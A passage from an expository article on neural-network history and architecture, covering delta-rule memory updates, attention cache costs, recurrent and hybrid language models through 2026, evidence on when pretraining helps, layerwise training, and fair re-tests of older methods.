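where the network chooses βₜ between 0 and 1. The model first reads what the memory returns for the new key, then writes only the difference. Starting again from S = (5, 2), suppose the key (1, 0) gets the new value 7. Plain addition would make the query return 5 + 7 = 12. With β = 1, the corrected rule gives 5 + (7 − 5) = 7.

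This is Widrow and Hoff's learning rule from 1959, which they used to train a system's weights. The rule returned nearly unchanged, but here a trained network uses it to update its own memory while reading a text. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) calls the model the "Delta Net", and several large language models from 2025 and 2026 use layers with that name.

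### What attention costs in memory

To avoid recomputing them, a transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache. Take a model with 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (sets of keys and values that the layer uses in parallel). If every key and value has 128 entries of 2 bytes, one token needs

32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

or 128 KiB. The second-to-last 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. A text of 100,000 tokens takes about 13 GB, and the processor has to read all of it to produce each new token.

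A recurrent layer with the same heads stores one 128-by-128 matrix per head instead. These matrices take up 32 × 8 × 128 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 8 MiB, at any sequence length. The attention cache reaches this size after 64 tokens.

In 2017 the size of the cache hardly mattered, because a sentence is short. By 2025 it had become a bottleneck, because developers wanted models to work through whole code repositories and write long chains of reasoning.

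### State-space models and hybrids

Going back to the LSTM would have solved the memory problem but brought back the slow training. An LSTM's next state is a non-linear function of its last one, so there is no general shortcut to step 1,000 that avoids the 999 steps before it. A linear update does have a shortcut. If Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + uₜ, then

S₄ = γ²S₂ + (γu₃ + u₄).

One processor can compute S₂ while another computes the bracket. A computer can split the text further and merge the pieces in pairs, covering about 1,000 positions in ten rounds.

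S4, which Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré published in 2021, used a linear form that control engineers call a state-space model:

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ, yₜ = Chₜ.

The matrices A, B and C are the same at every step, so each output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs so far, yₜ = Σₛ CA^(t−s)Bxₛ. This is a convolution, and a fast standard algorithm computes it for all positions at once. S4 solved a test with sequences of about 16,000 steps. Earlier models, including transformers, had done no better than guessing on that test.

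S4 was less good at language. Because its matrices never change, it processes a name that will matter later the same way as a filler word. In 2023, Gu and Tri Dao let B, C and the rate of forgetting depend on the current input, and called the result Mamba. This change rules out the convolution, so they merged pieces of the text as described above. A Mamba model with about 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size.

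Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, has an update that is almost the same as linear attention. As *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) writes it,

Sₜ = γₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ,

where γₜ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. Lightning Attention, another linear method, keeps γ fixed. Researchers had arrived at nearly the same formula from control engineering, from kernels and from fast weights. In 2024 Songlin Yang and colleagues found a way to train the Delta Net in parallel and then added forgetting to it, which gave Gated DeltaNet.

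A memory of fixed size still cannot hold every detail of a long text, such as a phone number near the beginning. Developers therefore built hybrids, which keep some attention layers for exact recall. Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in September 2025, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. That ratio would cut the cache in the example above from 128 to 32 KiB per token. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, released in October, uses the same ratio with Kimi Delta Attention, a version of Gated DeltaNet that controls forgetting more finely. ABI Research notes that IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combine attention with Mamba layers.

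*Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's report, describes the model as the first of its kind to outperform full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Moonshot made the comparison itself, at a size of 48 billion weights. MiniMax, another Chinese company, had just reported a very different experience.

### MiniMax's move back to full attention

MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, was a hybrid of Lightning Attention and full attention. In October, MiniMax released M2, which has full attention in all 62 layers. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led its pretraining, gives the difficulty of evaluation as the main reason. The earlier hybrid had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks, but at a larger scale it turned out to be clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information.

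MiniMax then designed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But nobody knew whether these tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or whether the hybrid had other, untested weaknesses. Evaluating models reliably on harder tasks also takes far more computation, which Sun found ironic because the research was meant to save computation.

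The other reasons were practical. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention once the text reaches a few thousand tokens. In practice, many linear designs spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating, and they are more sensitive to rounding. The available software also lacked good support for two common ways of saving work: reusing stored results when many requests begin with the same text, and letting a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together. Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that these are limits of current implementations and not of every efficient method.

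*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares full attention with a hybrid that uses sliding windows, in which a token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. MiniMax's published results therefore do not cover linear attention. On a test of finding the most common words in a text, full attention and the hybrid both scored 99 at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens full attention scored 90 and the hybrid 72. Results on shorter tasks were mixed. After fine-tuning, the hybrid did worse at fixing software (50.2 against 54.7) but better at simulated customer service for a shop (67.5 against 62.3).

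This is not a very fair test, even of sliding windows. MiniMax converted a model that had already started pretraining with full attention, and Sun thinks that the parts that find earlier information form early and hardly adjust afterwards. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that a sliding-window hybrid matched or beat full attention once each head could learn to give little or no weight to all tokens. Sun had denied that MiniMax failed because it lacked this feature, so the difference in training is probably the better explanation.

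MiniMax's account still mattered because few companies had tried a linear hybrid at that scale. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, Scholak (2025), whose team was developing hybrids, described worrying that the team was about to waste a lot of computing power on a dead end.

MiniMax did not keep M2's full attention for long either. It had predicted that more efficient attention would matter more as texts got longer, and its M3, from June 2026, uses sparse attention. Sparse attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens but uses only some of them for each query, so it saves computation but not much memory. A successor to M3 from October, with sparse attention in all 60 layers, still stores 120 KiB per token.

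### Open-weight models in late 2026

The strongest evidence for recurrence at scale is Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as "essentially a scaled-up production version" of Kimi Linear, with 2.8 trillion weights instead of 48 billion. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which is recurrent, and 24 use full attention. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, explains that each head in the recurrent layers uses one 128-by-128 matrix in place of the growing cache.

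K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, keeps the 69 recurrent layers and makes the other 24 sparse, so that each query uses at most 2,048 earlier tokens. It stores 33 KiB per token, or about 3.4 GB for 100,000 tokens. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon (both 53). This shows that a mostly recurrent model can compete with the best, but not that recurrent layers are better than attention, because the score also reflects the model's size, data and training.

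Most developers have restricted attention instead of adding recurrent layers. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 29 models dated between September and late November 2026. Six of them have recurrent layers, and all six also have attention. Only two models use full attention in every layer. The other 21 restrict attention, usually by using sliding windows, selecting tokens or compressing the cache. The gallery does not include every model released in that period, and the six recurrent models are not independent, since two derive from Kimi K3 and one is a fine-tuned Qwen model.

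Developers have not settled on one design, even within a single company. Z.ai replaced most of the attention layers in GLM-5.3-Flash with Kimi Delta Attention in August, but its GLM-5.4, from November, does not use it. GLM-5.4 does run 28 of its middle layers twice for each token, a kind of recurrence through the network's depth rather than along the text.

Models can also save memory without recurrence. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with 40 Mamba-2 layers and 8 attention layers, stores 8 KiB per token. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has no recurrent layers, but uses compressed attention to reduce the growing part of its main cache to about 3 KiB per token. Even K3.1 Pro has attention in a quarter of its layers, so both sides of a public wager on whether transformers would still lead in January 2027 could claim the model as support.

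## Experiments on when pretraining helps

Image researchers stopped using layerwise pretraining before they had agreed on why it worked. Why a technique works determines whether it will keep helping when networks, datasets or computers change. Since 2006, several groups have trained the same network with and without pretraining. The effect of pretraining ranged from halving the error rate to slightly reducing accuracy.

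### Two explanations for the early gains

Bengio and colleagues made one of the first comparisons in 2006 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A deep network with layerwise pretraining misclassified 1.2% of the test digits, and one without it misclassified 2.4%. A network with a single hidden layer and no pretraining misclassified 1.9%, so without pretraining, the extra layers made the network less accurate.

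There were two main explanations for why pretraining helps. The optimisation explanation is that pretraining helps gradient descent find weights with a lower training loss. The regularisation explanation is that it restricts the network to weights that work better on new examples, even if they fit the training examples less well. Comparing errors on the training digits should distinguish the two, but every deep network had a training error close to zero. A large top layer can memorise the digits even if the layers below it have learned little.

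Bengio and colleagues cut the top hidden layer to 20 units so that the network had to rely on its lower layers. The network without pretraining misclassified 0.59% of the training digits, while the pretrained one misclassified none. This supported the explanation that pretraining helps with optimisation.

However, they had used early stopping, which means ending training when the error on a separate set of examples stops improving. Early stopping is a form of regularisation, and it may have ended training before the network without pretraining had finished fitting the digits. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, repeated the test without early stopping. This time the pretrained network had a higher training error but still had a lower test error, as the regularisation explanation predicts.

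### Four hundred random starts

The early comparisons had used only a few sets of random starting weights. Erhan and colleagues trained networks with one to five hidden layers on MNIST, using up to 400 random seeds for each design. With pretraining, the test error fell steadily from one layer to four, then rose at five. Without it, the error rose after two layers and varied much more from seed to seed, and the five-layer networks failed to train.

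Pretraining leaves a network with larger weights than the usual random start, and this alone might have explained the gain. To check, Erhan and colleagues recorded the distribution of weights in each layer of a pretrained network, then drew new random weights from those distributions. With two hidden layers, the average test error was 1.77% from the usual random weights, 1.69% from the matched ones and 1.37% from real pretraining, so the arrangement of the weights mattered as well as their size. But they ran this check only on networks with one or two layers, which are too few for a signal that shrinks at each layer to fade much. Better random weights might still have made a network with four layers train well.

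Two other results fit the regularisation explanation. Pretraining hurt networks with small layers and helped those with large ones, as expected if it restricts the network, because a small network has little capacity to spare. Among deeper networks with the same training loss, the pretrained ones had lower test loss. Ordinary penalties on large weights helped much less than pretraining did.

Erhan and colleagues expressed the idea as a prior, a preference for some weights over others before training on labels begins. Suppose the space of possible weights θ divides into basins R₁, R₂ and so on, and that gradient descent never leaves the basin it starts in. If pretraining lands in basin Rₖ with probability πₖ, and the basin has volume vₖ, then the prior and the penalty it implies are

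P(θ) = πₖ/vₖ for θ in Rₖ, and penalty = −log P(θ).

A basin that pretraining almost never reaches has a very high penalty. Nobody can calculate πₖ or vₖ for a real network, and Erhan and colleagues offered the formula only as an illustration.

If pretraining helps by determining which basin the network starts fine-tuning in, its benefit should last however many labels there are. An ordinary penalty on large weights has less effect as the number of training examples grows, because it is traded off against fitting them. The choice of basin should keep its effect, because no amount of data can move the network to another basin once fine-tuning has started.

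### Does the benefit fade as labels grow?

Erhan and colleagues tested this prediction on a nearly endless stream of digits, generated by randomly distorting the MNIST images. The pretrained networks had 2.5 million updates without labels and 7.5 million with them, and the others had 10 million with labels. The pretrained networks still ended with lower error. They also did better on the examples they had trained on, which looks like an optimisation effect. The two explanations are hard to separate here, because a network that sees each image only once can hardly memorise it.

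Later practice contradicted the prediction. By 2015, LeCun and colleagues considered layerwise pretraining necessary only for small datasets. The most likely explanation is that more labels could not fix what made the 2010 networks hard to train. Those networks used sigmoid units and an old rule for setting initial weights that weakens the signal at every layer. Without pretraining, the three-layer network did worse than the one-layer network even with an unlimited supply of digits, so the problem was not a shortage of data. Rectified units and better initial weights later removed much of this difficulty.

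That answer is incomplete, because the one-layer networks also gained from pretraining, and the old starting weights should have done them little harm. The experiment on endless digits used only one random seed, and all its images were distortions of the same original digits. Erhan and colleagues warned that other data might lead to different conclusions.

### The same recipe with few labels and many

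In *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances* (2014), Paine, Khorrami and colleagues tested layerwise pretraining on a network with rectified units. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They pretrained convolutional autoencoders on all 50,000 training photographs without labels, then fine-tuned on different numbers of labelled ones.

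With 1,000 labelled photographs and 50 unlabelled ones for each of them, pretraining added 4.09 percentage points to an accuracy of 44.3%. Data augmentation (shifting and mirroring the photographs) added 2.67 points, and dropout added 0.59. With all 50,000 labels, and so one unlabelled photograph for each labelled one, pretraining lowered accuracy by 0.67 points from 80.2%.

Another table in the same paper, however, shows a gain at 1:1, from 82.73% to 83.64%. It comes from a separate experiment that repeats a 2011 test by Jonathan Masci and colleagues, who had trained on slightly shifted copies of the images. Paine and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The shifted copies probably account for it, since the comparison that found a loss used no augmentation and had a lower starting accuracy. Even in the repeated test, the gain shrank from 8.44 points at 50:1 to 0.91 at 1:1.

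A third comparison, with both augmentation and dropout, gave 86.70% without pretraining and 86.44% with it. On 10,000 test images, chance can move an accuracy of this size by about 0.8 points either way. The safest conclusion is that pretraining made almost no difference at 1:1, and it is unclear whether it helped or hurt.

These figures illustrate how the value of a technique depends on the bottleneck. The unlabelled photographs and the pretraining procedure stayed the same, and only the number of labels changed. A network with 1,000 labelled photographs has too few examples to learn which edges, textures and shapes are common, but it can learn this from the other 49,000. With 50,000 labels, the network sees every photograph during fine-tuning, so pretraining adds no new images. A researcher would have found the method useless after testing only at 1:1, but ranked it above augmentation and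 dropout after testing only at 50:1.

Other techniques can also help when labelled data is scarce. Paine and colleagues found that pretraining raised accuracy by 3.87 percentage points on STL-10, where they used 100 unlabelled photographs for each labelled one. When they also varied the colours of the labelled photographs during training, pretraining added only 1.69 points.

### Pretraining on labelled photographs

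In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested whether the usual pretraining on ImageNet's labelled photographs was necessary for finding objects in COCO, which has about 118,000 labelled training photographs. They changed little except how the network rescaled its internal activity and how long it trained. Object detection is usually scored by average precision (AP), from 0 to 100.

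The pretrained network's advantage disappeared with longer training. After 180,000 steps, it scored 40.3 and the network trained from random weights scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. Researchers had usually compared the two on schedules suited to fine-tuning, which made random starting weights look worse than they were. The longer schedule was fair because the pretrained network had already been trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs for about 100 passes.

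*Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (Zoph, Ghiasi et al., 2020) ran a similar comparison with a larger network and stronger data augmentation. The table shows both sets of results.

| Experiment on COCO | Labelled photographs | AP from random weights | AP with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| | 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| | 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| | 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
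| | 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Zoph and colleagues | about 24,000 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| | about 59,000 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| | 118,000 | 44.3 | 43.3 |

In both experiments, pretraining helped when labels were scarce and stopped helping when they were plentiful. This is further evidence against the claim that its benefit never fades, although here the pretraining itself used labels. In the first experiment, 10,000 photographs were enough to make pretraining unnecessary, but in the second, 24,000 were not, perhaps because its network was larger and its augmentation stronger.

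The number of photographs is also a crude measure of how much labelled data there is. On PASCAL VOC, which has about 15,000 training photographs, the network trained from random weights never caught up with the pretrained one, scoring 77.6 against 82.7. He and colleagues suspected this was because PASCAL VOC photographs contain fewer labelled objects, 2.3 on average against about 7 in COCO.

Augmentation again provided part of the benefit of pretraining. When Zoph and colleagues trained on all the COCO labels, pretraining raised AP by 0.3 with only flips and crops as augmentation, but lowered it by 1.0 with the strongest augmentation. Self-supervised pretraining with SimCLR did about as badly in that last setting.

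The ImageNet photographs were still useful for self-training, however. In this method, one network trains on COCO and then labels the objects in the ImageNet photographs, and a second network trains on both sets. This raised the score by 3.4 AP with a fifth of the COCO labels and by 1.3 AP with all of them. Pretraining had used the photographs to teach the network to sort images into categories, whereas self-training used them to teach it to find objects. Learning from extra images therefore still worked in a setting where pretraining on them had stopped working.

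### Text

Dai and Le's 2015 experiments suggest that pretraining relieved two bottlenecks in text classification. They had 25,000 labelled film reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones. A recurrent network without pretraining misclassified 13.5% of test reviews. The error rate fell to 10.0% when the network started from word2vec vectors, to 7.6% when the whole network was pretrained to predict the next word, and to 7.2% when it was pretrained to reproduce the text. Unlabelled data seems to have helped here because labels were scarce.

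But pretraining helped even more on a task with 560,000 labelled encyclopedia entries, where it cut the error of a recurrent network reading one character at a time from 13.6% to 1.5%. Labels were plentiful, and convolutional networks without pretraining had errors below 2%, so the recurrent network was probably hard to train. Dai and Le also reported that pretraining made training more stable. These results fit well with the explanation that pretraining helps optimisation, which had lost support for digit classifiers.

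In 2021 Danny Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the benefit changes with scale. They trained transformers on Python code, either from random weights or after pretraining on English text. They then worked out how much additional Python a model without pretraining would have needed to do equally well. When Python was scarce, this amount was roughly

D = k × F^0.18 × N^0.38,

where F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, N is the number of weights and k is a constant. Ten times as much Python makes D only about 1.5 times as large, so relative to the Python already available, the benefit falls to about 15% of what it was. Ten times as many weights make D about 2.4 times as large. With a great deal of Python, pretraining could even make small models worse.

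So the benefit of pretraining fades for language models too, as data for the final task grows. It has lasted in practice because developers keep training larger models and have little data for most of the tasks they want the models to do.

### Does layer-by-layer training work now?

These results leave open whether networks have to learn all their layers together. Training them together takes extra memory, because backpropagation has to store every layer's activity until the error signal comes back. In local learning, each part of a network learns from its own objective, so it can update immediately and free that memory. Unlike the 2006 method, which prepared networks for end-to-end training, local learning usually replaces it.

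Eugene Belilovsky and colleagues revived layerwise training with labels in 2019. They trained each new stage of an image network to classify the images, then froze it. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (Mansur and Zylberberg, 2026) reports that Belilovsky's group came close to backpropagation with eleven layers, but only by attaching a temporary classifier of several layers to each stage. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* had already tried a supervised version in 2006, with a test error of 2.0% on MNIST.

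Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, from 2022, goes further and uses no backward pass between layers. Each layer computes a "goodness" G, for example the sum of its squared activities, and learns to make it high for positive examples and low for negative ones. A positive example might be an image with its correct label attached, and a negative one the same image with a wrong label. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write the loss for each layer as

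−log σ(G(x⁺) − θ) − log σ(θ − G(x⁻)),

where σ is the logistic sigmoid, x⁺ and x⁻ are a positive and a negative example, and θ is a threshold.

Forward-forward does not work well in deep networks. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues got 95–96% accuracy with backpropagation and 31–42% with versions of forward-forward. Methods that gave each layer its own classifier were only about 5 to 8 points behind backpropagation.

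In another test, they divided a 12-layer network into blocks and let the error signal travel between layers within each block. Accuracy was 53.0% with 12 separate layers, 76.2% with two blocks of six and 78.7% with a single block, compared with 85.7% for ordinary backpropagation. In this network, isolating the layers accounted for about 26 points of the 33-point gap between separate layers and backpropagation, and the forward-forward objective itself accounted for about 7.

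Part of the trouble comes from training all the layers at once. Each layer's input keeps changing as the layers below it learn, and Wu and colleagues argue that this stops the loss from falling below a certain level. Their proof gives only an upper limit on the remaining error, so it doesn't establish that such a minimum exists, but a small simulation did show one.

The older practice of freezing each layer before training the next avoids this problem, and it can work in very wide networks. Mansur and Zylberberg trained networks on unlabelled CIFAR-10 photographs and then tested how well the learned features separated the categories. In a four-layer network with 32 times the usual width, layerwise training beat end-to-end training with all three random seeds. In one run, the layerwise network peaked at 78.3% accuracy and stayed near that level. The end-to-end network peaked at 77.4% and fell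 to 75.4%, so some of the advantage came from training it for too long.

The end-to-end network also had lower training loss despite its lower final accuracy, much as Erhan and colleagues had found with digits. With eight layers, layerwise training came close to end-to-end training but did not beat it. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) reports that its own layerwise method performed on a par with end-to-end training on a deeper image network, but says that no earlier layerwise method had done so.

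Most local training of language models has used blocks of several layers. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 125 million and 400 million weights in two or four blocks. The best versions of the smaller, 12-layer model had a perplexity (e raised to the log-perplexity, where lower is better) about 2% above backpropagation's with two blocks and 8% above with four. Wu and colleagues gave every layer its own objective in a 12-layer model of almost the same size, and its perplexity was 51% above backpropagation's. The two studies used different data and local objectives, but dividing a model more finely clearly seems to worsen its perplexity.

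Moon and colleagues also found a likely reason for the gap, which is that each block learned what was useful for its own prediction instead of preparing features for the next block. With four blocks, the first one already predicted the next token almost as well as the whole network. In 2009, Larochelle and colleagues had raised the same worry about older layerwise methods. Training the first block to also predict the token after next reduced the gap, but doing this in the later blocks increased it. Moon and colleagues' results come from a single random seed.

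*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scaled local learning to models with 2 billion weights. In earlier methods, each block learned its own readout, the matrix that turns internal activity into a score for every token. SOLO gives every block a copy of the final block's readout from the previous training step, so the blocks get some information from the end of the network without waiting for an error signal. Average accuracy on a set of standard tasks stayed within one point of backpropagation at every size. With four blocks, the gap in perplexity narrowed from 11.2% at 340 million weights to 6.1% at 2 billion.

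Wu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with a gap that grew from 20% to 51% as their models got larger. The results are compatible because Wu and colleagues' larger models also had more layers and therefore more divisions, whereas SOLO always had two or four blocks. But Yin and colleagues trained every model on the same 15 billion tokens, so the largest had the least data for its size. It is therefore uncertain whether the gap would keep narrowing if larger models also had more data.

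SOLO can speed up training when memory is short. With the network split across several processors, SOLO trained up to 1.44 times as fast as the best backpropagation run with the same split. The advantage depends on using few blocks, because each block needs a temporary network to make its own predictions. Yin and colleagues did not try eight blocks because that would have added 89% to the computation per token in their smallest model.

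## Re-tests of abandoned methods under equal conditions

A method can fall out of use because it is worse, or because researchers stop tuning it while they keep tuning its rivals. Papers on new methods often copy the old method's score from an earlier paper, so readers can't tell from the results table which explanation is right. Some researchers have since given both methods the same tuning budget, or given the old one a modern training recipe. In most of these re-tests, much of the newer method's lead disappeared, although the old method rarely clearly won. In other experiments, one method's lead over another grew with scale, and a small re-test would miss a lead like that.

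### The same tuning budget for old and new

Researchers have to choose settings, such as the step size and the amount of dropout, before every training run. Suppose two methods are equally good, and 5% of random settings give a top score with either. A researcher who tries 50 random settings of the first method has a 92% chance of finding a top score, while one who tries five of the second has a 23% chance.

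In 2016, two new recurrent designs overtook the LSTM on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text used to compare language models. One was the recurrent highway network, and the other, known as NAS, came from an automated search through thousands of candidates. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared all three designs with the same number of weights and used an automatic tuner to choose their settings. The tuner ran about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. The table shows perplexity on test text, where lower is better.

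| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier papers | Penn Treebank, re-test | Wikitext-2, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (1997) | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network (2016) | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS (2016) | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The earlier models had 24 to 28 million weights, and those in the re-test had 24 million. All three designs improved, but the LSTM improved most, moving from last place to first. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1.0 was too large to be chance. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) independently reported 57.3 with an LSTM of the same size.

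The re-test was itself weak on a third dataset, where the LSTM and the highway network tied at 1.30 bits per character, although the highway network's inventors had already reported 1.27. Melis and colleagues thought their runs were too short, at about a tenth of the original training. Even the re-tested LSTMs probably had room to improve, since *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022) retrained a 2019 LSTM variant without enlarging it and cut its bits per character by 1% to 5%.

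In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. They compared the two original loss functions from 2014 with five later ones on four datasets, using the same network design for nearly all of them. For each loss function, they tried 100 random settings per dataset, then retrained with the best setting 50 times. They found no evidence that any of the newer loss functions consistently beat the better of the two originals.

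Their results look less favourable to the original than this suggests. They measured how far the statistics of generated images were from those of real ones, so lower scores are better. The 2017 Wasserstein GAN had a lower average score than the original on all four datasets. The difference was negligible on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8) but large on photographs of celebrities (41.3 against 55.0). A refined version did better still on the celebrities (30.0) but much worse on the digits (20.3). So some of the newer methods had made real progress, but not on every kind of image.

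The largest discrepancy between published and re-tested results came from metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. The contrastive loss, from 2006, does this with pairs of images. If d is the distance between two images, the loss is

max(0, d − m₁) for a pair of the same class, and max(0, m₂ − d) for a pair of different classes.

The contrastive loss pulls matching images to within a distance m₁ and pushes others at least m₂ apart. Many later papers claimed relative accuracy gains of more than 100% over it. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) gave this loss and its successors 50 rounds of tuning each, on the same network, and averaged ten final runs. They measured how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class. On birds, the contrastive loss was the best, at 68.1%. On cars it reached 81.8% against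 85.5% for the best newer loss, and on products 73.1% against 76.2%, which are relative improvements of less than 5%.

Musgrave and colleagues traced many of the old methods' low scores to a 2016 paper that used only half as many pairs as images in each batch. With 32 images, that is 16 of 496 possible pairs. Later papers kept citing these scores instead of rerunning the old losses. Some also switched to a better network. One such switch raised accuracy on birds from 41.1% to 48.7% before any metric learning.

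### New recipes for old image networks

ResNet-50, a network with residual connections from 2015, was still a standard baseline for image recognition in 2021. A widely used version classified 76.1% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) raised this to 80.4% with a better training recipe, without changing the network. The new recipe made 600 passes through the training photographs instead of 90, blended photographs together, and changed the loss and the optimiser. With this recipe, ResNet-50 beat the standard version of ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers and scored 78.3%.

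They also compared it with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, which reads an image as a sequence of patches. They designed the best recipe they could for each network, with the same number of passes, and then tried both recipes on both networks.

| | ResNet-50's recipe | DeiT-S's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network scored higher than the other when both were trained with its own recipe, so using one recipe for both does not make a comparison fair. The fairest comparison is between their best scores, where DeiT-S leads by half a percentage point. That margin is small, since ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 80.0% when Wightman and colleagues changed only the random seed. On a newer set of test photographs, DeiT-S led by 1.3 points.

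In 2022, Zhuang Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the training recipe from the effect of the network's design. A modern recipe raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then changed the network one step at a time, borrowing ideas from vision transformers but keeping convolutions. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, reached about 82%, slightly above the 81.3% of a leading vision transformer of similar size. Just under half of the improvement came from training and the rest from changes to the network, so ConvNeXt is better evidence for convolution as a principle than for the 2015 ResNet.

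### How a small test can pick the wrong winner

Equal tuning at one size does not settle which method is better at another. Suppose an old and a new method have the losses

old: 4.0 × C^(−0.05), new: 4.2 × C^(−0.06),

where C is the amount of computation and the small test has C = 1. These numbers are invented, but measured losses often follow curves of this kind.

| Computation | Old method's loss | New method's loss |
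|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.20 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 3.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 2.42 |

In the small test, the new method would need 2.3 times as much computation to match the old one. The curves cross where C^0.01 = 4.2/4.0 = 1.05, which gives C = 1.05^100, or about 130 times the computation of the small test. The old method therefore still does better in a test 100 times larger. In a test 10,000 times larger, the old method would need 2.4 times as much computation to match the new one. A researcher who had run only the first two tests could have suspected that the new method would overtake the old one, because the gap had shrunk from 0.20 to 0.01.

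In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) looked for such crossings among ten designs, with models from about 15 million to 40 billion weights. One design, the Evolved Transformer, came from an automated search. On a set of language tasks called SuperGLUE, its second-smallest version scored 66.2 to the plain transformer's 65.3, but its largest version scored 78.3 to the plain transformer's 81.5. The small Evolved Transformer used 14% more computation than the small plain one, which is enough to explain its lead. It is safer to conclude that the two designs were about equal when small and that the plain one improved faster as size increased.

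Of all the designs Tay and colleagues tested, the plain transformer improved fastest with computation. It may have had an advantage, since they trained every design with a recipe closely based on one for a plain transformer. Two of their other results now look misleading. Performer, a form of linear attention, hardly improved with size, yet large models now use other forms of linear attention in most of their layers. The largest Switch Transformer, which sends each token through only part of the network, did worse than a version with about an eighth as many weights. Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled it badly, and sparse designs of this kind later became common. A large test can therefore also rank methods wrongly if researchers scale one of them badly.

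The best evidence for a growing lead concerns the LSTM. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 and 29 million weights on web text and tuned the learning rate for both. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extrapolate this to about 77 times at the scale of leading models in 2017. By contrast, undoing four later improvements to the transformer, including a change to its activation function, made it less efficient by about the same factor at every size.

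This does not contradict Melis and colleagues, who compared the LSTM with other recurrent networks, not with transformers. They also used small datasets that their models read many times, so preventing memorisation mattered a lot. Without one form of dropout, the LSTM's perplexity worsened from 58.3 to 64.5. Gundlach and colleagues found that dropout made results worse when there was plenty of fresh text. They acknowledge that much more thorough tuning might still improve how LSTMs scale. Nobody has published a hyperparameter search like Melis and colleagues' for LSTMs of every size, and one would be very expensive for large models.

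Older designs sometimes match newer ones at scale. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind pretrained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images, using about as much computation as large vision transformers. After fine-tuning, their best network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as the published transformer results. In image recognition, much of the transformer's apparent advantage at scale may have come from using more computation in training.

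A year later, Leo Feng and colleagues simplified the LSTM and a related network, the GRU, so that they could train quickly on modern processors. Their version of the GRU updates its memory by

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜcₜ,

where the gate zₜ and the new content cₜ depend only on the current input. In the original, both also depend on the previous memory, which rules out parallel training. The simplified networks came close to Mamba on several small tests. But this is a new procedure in the same family as today's hybrid models, and the tests were too small to show whether it avoids the poor scaling that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

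### Muon, Shampoo and AdamW

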